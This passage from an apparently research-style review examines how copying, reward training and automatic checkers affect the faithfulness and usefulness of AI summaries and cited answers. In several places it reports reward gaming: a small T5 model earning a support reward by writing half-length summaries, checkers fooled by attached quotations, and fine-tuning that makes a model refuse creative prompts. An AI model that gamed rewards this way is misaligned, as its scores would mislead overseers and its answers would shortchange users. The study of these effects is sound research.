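| Original, minus claims the model couldn't recall | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Letting the model write its own references didn't help, because it put its mistakes into them. Removing the claims it couldn't recall gave the most reliable answers, but the model then refused to write half the biographies and produced about half as many supported claims. It also became too cautious elsewhere, refusing 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

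For many uses, the simpler method in the fourth row looks better. It removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. Judging by the percentages, it cut the number of unsupported claims in the biographies from about 9,000 to about 6,100 while keeping almost all the supported ones.

FActScore, a popular measure, obscures this trade-off because it averages the share of supported claims over all answers and counts a refusal as 100% supported. Removing unrecalled claims raised the biography score from 34.1 to 76.4, but without the refusals, the average for the biographies the model did write works out to about 52.

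Another experiment bears on whether references teach guessing. Becker and colleagues trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only the share of facts in the answers that were known.

| Known claims in the references | Supported share in biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |

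All three versions were trained on the same number of refusals, yet only the one trained entirely on known claims refused often. Examples of refusing seem to have little effect if the other answers contain claims the model doesn't know. Interference alone wouldn't obviously produce this result, so guessing is probably part of what models learn from such references. However, the answers with no known claims were also somewhat shorter, and the test used only one model. There was no real gain between 0% and 50% known claims, which suggests that a partial clean-up may achieve little.

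Rewritten references of this kind suit only the model they were made for, because a larger model would know more of the facts. They have also been tested only with imitation. With an overlap reward, their effect would depend on the formula. If an editor cut the bridge reference to "A bridge is shut until spring", the faithful output would score 1. But "A bridge built in 1850 is shut until spring" contains all the same words, so its recall would also be 1, despite the invented date. Its precision would be only 6/9. A cleaned reference therefore discourages invention only if the reward also penalizes words that the reference doesn't contain, and such a reward would penalize true additions too.

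## Whether faithfulness rises when copying is held fixed

Cleaner reference answers and rewards for supported statements can both make a model more faithful, but so can copying more of the source. To separate better writing from more copying, researchers have to compare models that copy the same amount. Ladhak and colleagues developed a way to do this for summaries.

### A baseline for each level of copying

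Ladhak and colleagues sorted a dataset's training examples by coverage, the share of each reference summary's words that came from its source, and split them into four groups. They then trained a separate version of BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, on each group, without doing anything to encourage faithfulness. The four models learned to copy to different degrees, so they show how faithful an ordinary model is at each level of copying. Ladhak and colleagues call this the control curve. A method that lands above the curve has improved faithfulness by more than increased copying would explain.

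The main dataset was Gigaword, where a model reads the first sentence of a news article and writes a headline. The researchers avoided CNN/Daily Mail because its references copy so much from the articles, and XSum because most of its references contain unsupported details. Three people judged whether each headline was faithful for 200 articles, and the score is the percentage of favourable judgements.

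| Training examples | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.25 | 71.83 |
| Second quarter | 60.57 | 79.50 |
| Third quarter | 73.64 | 86.67 |
| Most copied quarter | 86.94 | 89.17 |

Copying helps most when coverage is low. Each extra point of coverage comes with about 0.7 points of faithfulness between the first two models, but only about 0.2 between the last two.

Ladhak and colleagues used the curve to test two earlier methods. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model predicts especially poorly, which often contain unsupported details. The other uses a checker called DAE to find unsupported words in the references and trains the model only on the remaining words. Neither method uses a reward, but the test works for any kind of training.

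The paper plots the results without printing each system's distance from the curve. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives an estimate. Loss Truncation has a coverage of 79.55, which falls between the third and fourth models, so the curve's value there is

86.67 + (79.55 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) ÷ (86.94 − 73.64) = 87.78

Its actual faithfulness was 87.17, about 0.6 points lower. The last two columns below come from this calculation, not from the paper.

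| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all examples | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.14 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.78 | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.23 | 86.33 | 87.53 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 81.70 | +2.5 |

Both earlier methods beat the model trained on all examples, but neither reached the curve. A developer could have done at least as well by training on the more heavily copied examples and ignoring faithfulness altogether. (The researchers also tested how-to articles from WikiHow, where DAE training did land above the curve. But the paper's tables disagree about the ordinary model's scores on WikiHow, so Gigaword is the safer guide.)

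### What the curve does and doesn't prove

Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods improved faithfulness mainly by copying more, but their figures support a weaker claim. Loss Truncation scored 3.8 points higher than the ordinary model, while the curve suggests that its extra coverage should have added only about 0.6 points. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something else. The method looks unimpressive because the ordinary model was so far below the curve.

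Part of the reason may be that the curve bends. Suppose a system used the model that copies least for half its articles and the model that copies most for the other half. Its coverage would average 68.6 and its faithfulness 80.5, which is 3.4 points below the curve, even though neither model had become worse. A model trained on all the examples probably varies its copying in a similar way.

The control models also differ in more than copying. References that take most of their words from the source leave less room for unsupported facts, so the third and fourth models probably learned from cleaner examples. Some of the curve's rise may therefore come from better references.

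The smaller differences could also be due to chance. With 200 articles, a score of about 87% has a standard error of between 1.4 and 2.4 points, depending on how often the three judges agree. All the systems summarized the same articles, which makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but a gap of 0.6 or 1.2 points is still weak evidence of a real difference.

### Choosing when to copy

The only system above the curve on Gigaword was the researchers' own selector. For each article, the four control models each wrote a headline, and a checker estimated whether each headline was faithful. The selector then picked the headline with the least copying among those that passed. The checker was FactCC, which the researchers trained further on their human judgements and tested only on articles it hadn't trained on.

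The selector's headlines had 11.5 points less coverage than the ordinary model's and were slightly more faithful. The researchers tried five other thresholds for passing a headline, and all five versions were also above the curve, by 0.1 to 2.8 points on the same calculation. These versions chose from the same headlines, so they don't independently confirm the result, but they show that it doesn't depend on one threshold.

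None of this made any model better at paraphrasing. The selector improved the trade by working out, article by article, where paraphrasing was safe.

A perfect selector could do far better. When the researchers used the human judgements to pick the most faithful headline for each article, and the least copied one in a tie, faithfulness reached 98% at a coverage of only 63.55. For nearly every article, at least one of the four models had written a headline that the judges accepted. The 98% is somewhat inflated because the same judgements both chose and scored the headlines, so any headline the judges passed by mistake counts as a success. Even so, it suggests that models could often paraphrase faithfully and that the hard part was identifying the faithful paraphrases.

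### One model at several levels of copying

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, avoided the problem of differently trained control models. They took one trained model and changed how much it copied while it was writing. Their method multiplies the probability of a summary by a discount for every copied fragment:

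discount = 2^(−L² ÷ h²)

where L is the fragment's length in words and h sets the strength. With h = 4, a four-word fragment halves the probability and an eight-word fragment cuts it to a sixteenth. Turning the discount upside down rewards copying instead.

They applied this to four BART models and had people judge 600 summaries at each of 17 settings. Their abstractiveness score runs from 0 for pure copying to 100 for entirely new wording. They then fit a straight line to each model's results to estimate its faithfulness (which they call factuality) at an abstractiveness of 50.

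| Training data | Abstractiveness, no discount | Faithfulness, no discount | Faithfulness at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 17.6 | 91.2 | 84.4 |
| Multi-News, first 800 words | 37.0 | 73.5 | 68.9 |
| Multi-News, first 500 words | 45.9 | 66.5 | 64.4 |
| XSum | 80.8 | 45.3 | 56.7 |

The gap between CNN/Daily Mail and XSum shrinks from 46 points to 28 when copying is equal, so copying explains some of it but not most. (The XSum figure is a slight extrapolation, since the researchers never got that model below 55.8.)

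The two Multi-News models point to another cause of unfaithfulness. Both were trained on the same summaries of groups of news articles, but one was given only the first 500 words of each group, so more of its reference summaries mentioned things missing from its input. At equal abstractiveness, that model was 4.5 points less faithful, as one would expect if unsupported references teach models to invent.

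In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) also did not change the model's training. As BART generates a summary, their program tries several possible next words, completes the summary from each one and scores the result against the article. It then favours words that lead to well-supported summaries. On 200 XSum articles, this raised the share of summaries that people judged free of errors from 43.5% to 56.5%, while abstractiveness fell by 7% of its starting value.

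Dreyer and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much that drop in abstractiveness would raise faithfulness. When they lowered their XSum model's abstractiveness from 80.8 to 74.5, a similar change, faithfulness rose by 6.4 points. Copying might therefore account for nearly half of the 13-point gain. Judges also found the new summaries more informative, so the gain didn't come from including less information.

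### How much of a reward's gain copying can explain

Roit and colleagues provide the best test of an actual reward, although they didn't build a control curve. They first trained T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion parameters, to imitate XSum's references. They then rewarded it based on a checker's estimate of the probability that the article entails the summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the article is. They also used a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its behavior before the reward training.

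The table compares two strengths of that penalty, but the two versions also differed in how randomly they chose words. Three people rated summaries of each of 100 articles, holding them to the same strict standard as XSum's own references.

| Measure | Imitation only | Stronger penalty | Weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the checker | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Fully supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
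| Salient, according to raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With the weaker penalty, the share of fully supported summaries rose by 29 points, while coverage rose by only 6 points. Density stayed below 1, so the model was not copying long passages.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the model hardly copied more after the reward. Before the reward, an average summary had about 15 words that also appeared in the article and 7 that didn't. Afterwards, it had about 13 and 4. Coverage rose because the model dropped a larger share of its new words, which include invented names and places, than of its shared ones. Coverage is therefore a flawed control, because a model that only deletes its fabrications will appear to have copied more, and the test will subtract some of its real improvement.

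Still, copying may have contributed. Density rose by about a quarter. When Dreyer and colleagues pushed their XSum model towards copying, density rose by a similar proportion and faithfulness rose by 6.4 points. If copying had the same effect here, it would explain roughly a fifth of the 29-point gain.

Shorter summaries also give a model fewer chances to make errors. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.75 between the length of scientific summaries and their faithfulness scores. But length limits don't always help. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a limit cut the rate of unfaithful content from 9.0% to 5.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but raised it from 15.7% to 18.2% for Jais-70B. If every word were equally likely to introduce an error, shortening the summaries from Roit and colleagues' model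 from 21.7 words to 17.7 would raise the supported share from 27.3% to about 35%, which is another quarter of the gain.

These estimates are rough because they rely on data from a different model and different raters. Even added together, they explain less than half of the improvement.

The rest seems to have come largely from leaving out details or making them less precise. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries that the checker had reclassified during training with the stronger penalty, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had left out a detail such as a time, place or cause. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, for example by saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" rather than "landed in Florida". In 16, it had changed the main claim. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

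Leaving out an unsupported detail improves a summary, and the raters' salience scores suggest that the summaries kept the important information. But the same incentive can lead a model to leave out too much. Roit and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, and the smallest, with 220 million parameters, learned to earn the reward by writing summaries half as long as the references.

The gain was probably larger than usual because of the dataset. Training on XSum's references had led the model to add unsupported details, which left the reward a clear problem to correct. A T5 model trained on Reddit posts and tested on CNN/Daily Mail had much less room to improve. There the reward raised the checker's entailment rate from 92.5% to 95.0%, while density fell from 5.50 to 5.32.

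Comparisons with other methods also suggest that copying isn't enough to make summaries faithful. FactPegasus, a summarizer designed to be faithful, copied more than a small T5 model trained with the reward (a density of 1.42 against 1.06), yet the checker rated fewer of its summaries as supported (62.0% against 79.9%). That comparison favours the T5 model, which was trained to score well on the same checker. On a separate measure based on questions and answers, the T5 model led by only four points.

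*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization* (2022) reports that a reward fitted to human-written summaries increased both factuality and new wording. So improving one doesn't always mean giving up some of the other, at least by the paper's measures.

### Checkers that mistake copying for faithfulness

All these comparisons depend on how faithfulness is judged. Human judgement is expensive, so most studies use an automatic checker, and many checkers overrate the faithfulness of copied text.

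Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared two checkers with human ratings of faithfulness for 16 summarization systems on CNN/Daily Mail. Both checkers' scores correlated more strongly with density, a measure of how much a summary copies, than with the human ratings. FactCC's correlations were 0.59 with density and 0.36 with the ratings, and DAE's were 0.76 and 0.38.

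They then tested each measure on pairs of systems and counted how often it identified the one that people had rated as more faithful. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | All pairs | Pairs of faithful systems that copy less |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Checker trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Across all pairs, measuring density alone worked as well as either checker. When the systems were all fairly faithful and copied less, the checkers did worse than guessing. These comparisons matter most for deciding whether a model has become better at paraphrasing.

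The last row shows that training can partly correct the bias. Durmus and colleagues trained a new checker while penalizing it for keeping information that would reveal a summary's density. This checker did better on both kinds of pairs, though 59.2% is still far from reliable.

Newer checkers are better but share the weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, took summaries containing errors and added random sentences from the source without fixing the errors. Most of the six measures they tested gave the longer versions higher scores. In many cases, the score rose at least as much as it did when the error was corrected. If such a checker supplied the reward, a model would earn a higher reward for attaching a quotation to a false statement.

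This trick mostly failed on GPT-4o-mini, which was given written instructions for judging summaries. But it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it scored a true summary that the source didn't support above a supported one about 3% of the time, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

This kind of bias affects a control curve less than a raw score, because systems at the same point on the curve copy equally and should receive similar undeserved credit. Some bias remains, because two systems can have equal coverage but different density, and a checker may score the one with longer copied fragments higher. Human judges are safer, and Ladhak, Dreyer, Wan and Roit all used them for their main results.

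### Near-copies that count as new writing

Measures of copying can be fooled too. The source text in the bridge example began, "The council closed the old bridge on Monday because engineers had found cracks in two supports." Suppose a model writes:

> The council shut the old bridge Monday because engineers had discovered cracks in two supports.

This sentence replaces two words of the original and drops one. Coverage is still high, at 13/15 or 0.87. But density is only 3.0, compared with 16 for the original copied in full, because the changes break the copied text into four short fragments. None of these is five words long, so under Pham and colleagues' rule the whole sentence counts as the model's own.

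Dreyer and colleagues designed their abstractiveness score with such cases in mind. It combines the shares of one- to four-word sequences found in the source with the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with gaps. The bridge sentence is about 60% abstractive by that formula, before a small adjustment for rare counts. A model could therefore look good at an abstractiveness of 50 while doing little more than swapping synonyms.

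This matters for training because, as Pham and colleagues found, checkers accept near-copies more often than freer rewording. Some of that preference is justified, since a light edit is less likely to introduce a mistake. But a model that learns to edit lightly can score above a density-based control curve without learning to explain anything in its own words.

### Evidence from current models

The results from Ladhak, Dreyer, Wan and Roit all come from BART and T5, which are old and small by today's standards. Current models make fewer mistakes when they paraphrase, so their control curves are probably higher and flatter, which would leave less to gain from copying.

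Language models still differ in how much they copy. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared one-sentence summaries of scientific abstracts and found that Llama 4 and gpt-oss used the most new wording, while Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed closer to the source. All of them used less new wording than human researchers did.

One current model can copy more than another without being more faithful. In *SAUCE* (2026), a study of summaries of translated text, GPT-4o had the highest faithfulness score even though Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-R1 kept more of the source's wording. GPT-4o tended to turn specific statements into general ones, much as Roit and colleagues' model did, so its higher score may have come partly from making fewer specific claims that could be wrong.

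Even within a single system, more copying tends to go with higher faithfulness scores. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) found that extracted summaries were the most faithful according to MiniCheck, although this kind of checker is likely to favour them. *BLooP* (2026) nudges a model towards two-word sequences from the source and reports better faithfulness with a "modest reduction" in new wording. On CNN/Daily Mail, however, the share of the references' new words that the model also produced fell from 4.0% to 2.0%. Without a control curve, it's hard to know whether the method beats ordinary copying.

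None of these four studies compares faithfulness at equal levels of copying. Pham and colleagues come closest, using a later version of the same idea that counts errors only in sentences the model words itself. They sorted those sentences into three groups by how closely each resembled a sentence in the passages, then compared models within each group. In 58 of 60 comparisons, across four models and five question sets, the error rate was lower after training with a reward that gives no credit for copied sentences.

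This is good evidence that newer models can become more faithful without moving closer to the source. The judge was a language model, though, and the largest model tested had 9 billion parameters. The sentences were also matched by closeness to the source, not by difficulty, so a model could still lower its error rate by choosing easier things to say.

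## What copied answers cost in synthesis and usefulness

An answer can be faithful to its sources in every sentence and still leave the reader to work out most of what they wanted to know. For example, someone who asks which of two treatments is better wants a comparison, but often no source makes one. Researchers call a statement synthesis if it combines several parts of the sources and appears in none of them. A model that only copies can't write such a statement. It also can't shorten a long explanation, put it in simpler words or open with a plain yes or no unless a source already does.

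### Two trials that disagree

Suppose someone asks whether a new drug relieves headaches, and a search finds two invented trials:

> Trial A: "We studied 40 adults. The headache cleared within two hours in 14 of the 20 who took the drug and 8 of the 20 who took a placebo. We conclude that the drug relieves headaches."

> Trial B: "We studied 800 adults. The headache cleared within two hours in 200 of the 400 who took the drug and 206 of the 400 who took a placebo. We conclude that the drug does not relieve headaches."

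A model that copies might give the two conclusions one after the other. Both sentences are faithful, but the reader learns only that the trials disagree. A model writing in its own words could answer the question:

> The drug probably doesn't relieve headaches. The trial that found no benefit was twenty times larger than the one that found a benefit. Across both trials, 214 of 420 people recovered on the drug and 214 of 420 on the placebo.

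The same result comes from averaging the trials by size. In trial A, the recovery rate was 30 percentage points higher with the drug (70% against 40%). In trial B, it was 1.5 points lower (50% against 51.5%). Weighting each difference by the number of people gives

(40 × 30 + 800 × (−1.5)) ÷ (40 + 800) = 0

An average that ignored the trials' sizes would give about 14 points in the drug's favour. The answer therefore depends on a comparison that neither passage contains. (A careful reviewer would also ask whether the trials differed in their patients or doses.)

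Now suppose a support checker reads one passage at a time and accepts a sentence if either passage supports it.

| Sentence | Trial A alone | Trial B alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug relieves headaches." | Supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| "The drug probably doesn't relieve headaches." | Not supported | Supported | Supported |
| "The trial that found no benefit was twenty times larger…" | Not supported | Not supported | Supported |
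| "Across both trials, 214 of 420 people recovered…" | Not supported | Not supported | Supported |

The copied answer receives a support reward of 1, while the synthesis receives only 1/3 because its two most informative sentences need both passages to support them. An answer that mentioned only the small trial and said the drug works would also receive 1. A reward built on this checker would therefore discourage the comparison and give the maximum score to the most misleading answer.

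By contrast, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used large language models as judges in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, and one of their prompts lets a judge combine several excerpts to support a sentence. Such a judge could accept the combined totals. But the prompt allows only trivial outside knowledge, so the judge might still reject "probably doesn't", since neither passage states that larger trials deserve more weight. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues also note that smaller, specialized checkers often can't read long texts or do the reasoning that some claims require.

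### Where quoted answers fail readers

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, tested what readers lose as an answer stays closer to its sources. They used 480 questions of four kinds and produced five versions of each answer:

- **Extracts:** a list of source passages, each about 1,000 characters long.
- **Quoted:** short quotations joined by as few other words as possible.
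- **Paraphrased:** the same information in different words.
- **Entailed:** a rewrite that may leave things out and draw conclusions, but only ones that follow from the quotations.
- **Free:** a rewrite that may also add claims from the model's memory.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted version, then turned it into the last three. Thirty-one annotators rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 3, and checked its citations.

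Answers seemed more fluent and more useful as they moved away from the sources' wording. But paraphrasing alone often didn't help. On medical questions and questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia pages, paraphrased answers were no more useful than quoted ones. Ratings rose when the model could also drop details and draw conclusions.

One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four sentences about the films and their directors, including the directors' nationalities, but didn't say whether they were the same. The paraphrased answer did likewise at greater length, while the entailed answer began with "No".

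The researchers then examined quoted answers that had missed the top rating and classified their problems. The last three columns show the share of these answers with each problem, and an answer could have more than one.

| Kind of question | Missed the top rating | Too long | No conclusion | Unsuitable style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 31% | 37.5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| "Explain to a third-grader" | 28% | 43.6% | 7.7% | 71.8% |
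| Facts from several pages | 26% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 0% |
| Medical advice | 19% | 80% | 8% | 0% |

Readers therefore lose different things depending on what they asked for. A child asking about the Episcopal Church got a quotation about "episcopal and synodical governance". Someone who asked how often to check their blood sugar got nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger, when the main answer was "as often as your doctor advises". Quoted answers averaged 57 words, compared with 33 for entailed ones.

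When a quoted answer had missed the top rating, its entailed version received that rating 89.6% of the time and its paraphrased version 65.4%. Both figures probably overstate the benefit of rewriting, because some of the low ratings were bad luck and would have risen on a second rating anyway, and because rewriting gave GPT-4 another chance to improve its work. The gap between the two versions still fits the other results, since both had these advantages but only the entailed version could leave out material and draw conclusions.

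About three quarters of the quoted answers in the sample received the top rating (first column of the table), which also limits the case against quotation.

### Better citations and lower ratings

In an earlier study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to four search products that people were already using and that write answers with citations. Thirty-four annotators rated each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5 and checked whether the citations supported the sentences they were attached to. The researchers also measured copying by calculating BLEU between the supported sentences and the evidence on the cited pages.

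| System | Usefulness | Citations that support their sentence | BLEU with cited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 28.6 |

The system with the most accurate citations seemed least useful, and the correlation between citation accuracy and perceived usefulness was −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this, because copied text nearly always agrees with its source but may not answer the question. For example, when they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution instead.

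That explanation is plausible, but a correlation across four systems is weak evidence for it. The link with copying comes mostly from Bing Chat. Among the other three, YouChat copied more than Perplexity and still got a higher rating. The products also differed in many ways besides copying, and all of them scored well above 4.

Differences in fluency between queries give the explanation some independent support. Answers were least fluent when the information had to be pieced together from several cells of a table. One such query asked how many Grammys Beyoncé had won without Destiny's Child. The pages might give her total or the group's first award, and the systems tended to string such facts together without working out the number.

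These products and GPT-4 are now old. A newer comparison by Pham and colleagues tested whether training with a support reward makes answers more useful. Two language models judged whole answers, using instructions written to favour neither copied text nor padding. Training with a KL penalty raised the average reward from 83.5 to 92.7, but the trained models' answers won only about 43% of comparisons with answers from before training, counting a tie as half a win. The trained models' answers also covered slightly less of the reference answers' content (42.0%, down from 45.0%).

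In a blind comparison, human annotators preferred answers from models trained with no credit for copied sentences to answers from models given this ordinary training, by 28 to 14. Copying can't be the whole reason, since the ordinary training made the two Qwen models refuse more often without making them copy more.

### Whether summarizers combine their sources

A model that writes in its own words may still fail to weigh the evidence properly. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested this with film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, whose staff summarize the critics' opinions of each film. A good summary should sound as positive as the reviews were overall. The researchers used a separate model to estimate how positive each summary sounded, then compared that estimate with the share of critics who liked the film.

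Next, they took films with mixed reviews and removed between 10% and 100% of the positive or negative ones. A summarizer that combines its sources should change its verdict to match the remaining reviews. The table shows the correlation in both tests and the ROUGE-1 scores against the staff's summaries.

| Summarizer | All reviews | Some reviews removed | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes staff | 0.84 | – | – |
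| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 16.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.78 | 0.74 | 26.2 |
| PRIMERA | 0.78 | 0.76 | 25.4 |
| QT, which only copies | 0.79 | 0.80 | 12.2 |

GPT-4 did best with the full set of reviews, ahead of even the human writers, but its summaries were about four times as long as theirs, which may have made the tone easier to detect. With some reviews removed, it fell behind eight of the other models. The researchers suggest that models may have memorized summaries of these films. If so, GPT-4's score on the full set partly reflects memorized information about the films' reputations.

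QT's results suggest that synthesis does not always require new wording. QT groups similar sentences and copies representative ones, and it matched the critics' overall opinion about as well as the best of the models trained for the task. When some reviews were missing, it did better than all the others. Film reviews suit this method because each one is a short opinion, and a fair sample of opinions conveys the average. Copying representative sentences from the two headache trials would not have produced the combined totals. DeYoung and colleagues didn't try QT on medical evidence, where the summaries are written very differently from the trial reports.

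The ROUGE column shows a separate problem for overlap rewards. GPT-4 and QT had the highest correlations with the full reviews and the lowest ROUGE scores in the table. A reward based on these reference summaries would have favoured the models that were worse at conveying the critics' verdict. (GPT-4's length probably lowered its score too.)

Shuffling the reviews also changed the tone of the summary for most of the models. GPT-4's summaries changed less than most, and QT is designed so that order has no effect.

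The medical half of the study is harder to interpret because the program used to classify the summaries was unreliable. This half used about 2,600 reviews of clinical trials and compared each summary with the statistical analysis on whether a treatment had a significant effect. According to the program's classifications, even the human-written summaries agreed with the analysis only 68.6% of the time. A summarizer that never reported an effect would have scored about the same, because only around a third of the reviews found one.

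Newer models are good at combining facts when the question has a definite answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with the same search engine on 1,884 questions, most of which required several steps. One was to find the sum of three boxers' birth years. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% correctly and GPT-5 77.7%. Combining facts in this way is a different skill from deciding how much weight to give a small trial relative to a large one, and the test graded only the final answer.

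Models can reach a correct answer through unfaithful reasoning steps. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check 2,044 reasoning steps written by ten models. They counted a step as faithful if the sources stated it or if it followed from facts in several passages, so they didn't penalize synthesis itself. On two sets of questions that required combining passages, 44% and 49% of the steps were unfaithful, compared with 29% and 31% on two sets of exam questions about a single passage. The researchers chose cases on which automatic judges disagreed, so ordinary error rates are probably lower. About half of the reasoning chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer.

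### Screening out faithful but useless answers

FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark from Jacovi and colleagues, is designed to stop models from scoring well by writing very little. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that calls for a long answer. Judges decide whether the document supports every claim in the answer and whether the answer is "eligible", meaning that it adequately addresses the request. An ineligible answer counts as inaccurate even if the document supports every claim in it.

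For example, a user might supply a company's annual report and ask why revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the report but ineligible, because it gives no reasons. A support reward can teach a model to write sentences like this.

In the first version of the benchmark, three language models judged each answer, and it was ineligible only if all three agreed that it was. The rule lowered most models' scores by a few points. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 85.8 to 82.9 and lost first place.

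The rule probably missed many useless answers. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 answers with known labels, and each judge apparently missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones. Because all three judges had to agree, the rule could catch no more than the judge that caught the fewest, which was at most about 19% in that test. The researchers chose this rule because they wanted to remove only the worst answers and keep the benchmark focused on support.

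Cheng and colleagues kept the eligibility check but replaced the judges with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In results from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Newer models didn't always do better, and GPT-5.1 scored only 50.0%. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the judges changed. The new judges can also be too strict, as in a test where GPT-5 rejected 27% of the answers that people had labeled fully supported.

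The eligibility check tests whether an answer is responsive, not whether it combines information well. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page describes FACTS Grounding as a test of whether answers "correctly synthesize information" from a long document. But Jacovi and colleagues told the people writing the prompts to avoid requests that needed logical reasoning, mathematics or expert knowledge. Weighing the two headache trials would need some of each. A model could probably satisfy many of the remaining requests by quoting the right paragraphs.

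### When readers are better off with quotations

Usefulness ratings have a serious weakness because readers often can't tell when an answer is wrong. YouChat had the highest rating in the search study, yet its citations fully supported only 11.1% of its statements. Worledge and colleagues found the same combination in the August and September 2024 version of Google Gemini. Annotators rated its answers about as useful as the entailed ones, but its citations fully supported only 15.0% of its sentences, less than a fifth of the share for entailed answers. Both groups call their measure "perceived utility" for this reason. An unsupported sentence may still be true, but readers can't easily check.

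Synthesis also takes longer to check. Annotators took more than 40% longer to verify a sentence when the quotations were paraphrased. Answers that GPT-4 wrote freely, with citations added afterwards, took up to three times as long to check as quoted answers. Their sentences also had more citations to read, so the wording wasn't the only cause.

Simplification can change the meaning too. In the entailed answer for the third-grader, the Episcopal Church's leaders "work together to make sure everyone agrees", but the cited source mentioned only an emphasis on shared authority. A church governed by a convention with two houses can share authority without everyone agreeing. A child would find the simpler version easier to read but would get a false idea of how the church makes decisions.

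Many requests don't need synthesis. FACTS Grounding includes questions such as "What did the first circuit conclude?" and "which famous economists are mentioned?", which a quotation or a list answers. Readers may prefer copied text when the source already puts the main points first, as Ziegler and colleagues' labelers did with news articles. In the search study, usefulness was highest for questions with a short answer that the systems could take directly from Wikipedia.

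Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation for a lawyer searching case documents, because the lawyer will build the argument and mainly needs to find the right passages. For a patient who wants to understand a medical record, they recommend paraphrased or entailed answers, with an expert to check them.

The entailed answers show that a model can draw conclusions without making its citations much less reliable. The researchers found 23 faulty citations among 998 in those answers, compared with 3 among 1,383 in the quoted ones. In the headache example, the model could give its verdict first and then quote the patient counts from each trial, so the reader would get a direct answer and could quickly check the addition.

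## Questions that the reference does not answer

Often the sources given to a model lack the fact that the user wants. For example, a user might supply an article about a bridge's closure and ask when the bridge opened, which the article doesn't say. The model can then decline to answer, answer from memory or write about something else in the article. Different rewards favour different responses, often for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true.

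### Four responses to one question

The earlier article about a council that closed a bridge because of cracks in two supports doesn't mention when the bridge opened. Suppose it opened in 1890 and the reference answer is "It is not clear when the old bridge opened." The table scores four responses. Overlap is one-word ROUGE recall, and the last column is a reward that gives 1 unless a document found by the checker contradicts the response.

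| Response | Overlap | Support | Contradiction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies: "The council closed the old bridge on Monday." | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Declines: "The article does not give the year it opened." | 0.44 | Usually 1 | 1 |
| Correct from memory: "The old bridge opened in 1890." | 0.44 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong from memory: "The old bridge opened in 1850." | 0.44 | 0 | 1, or 0 if a document gives the true year |

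The copied sentence shares three of the reference's nine words, and each of the other answers shares four. An invented year therefore overlaps with the reference as much as an honest refusal in slightly different wording does. If the score combined recall with precision, both answers that give a year would score 0.53 and the refusal 0.44, because the refusal is longer. A refusal would clearly score highest only if it happened to repeat the reference's wording.

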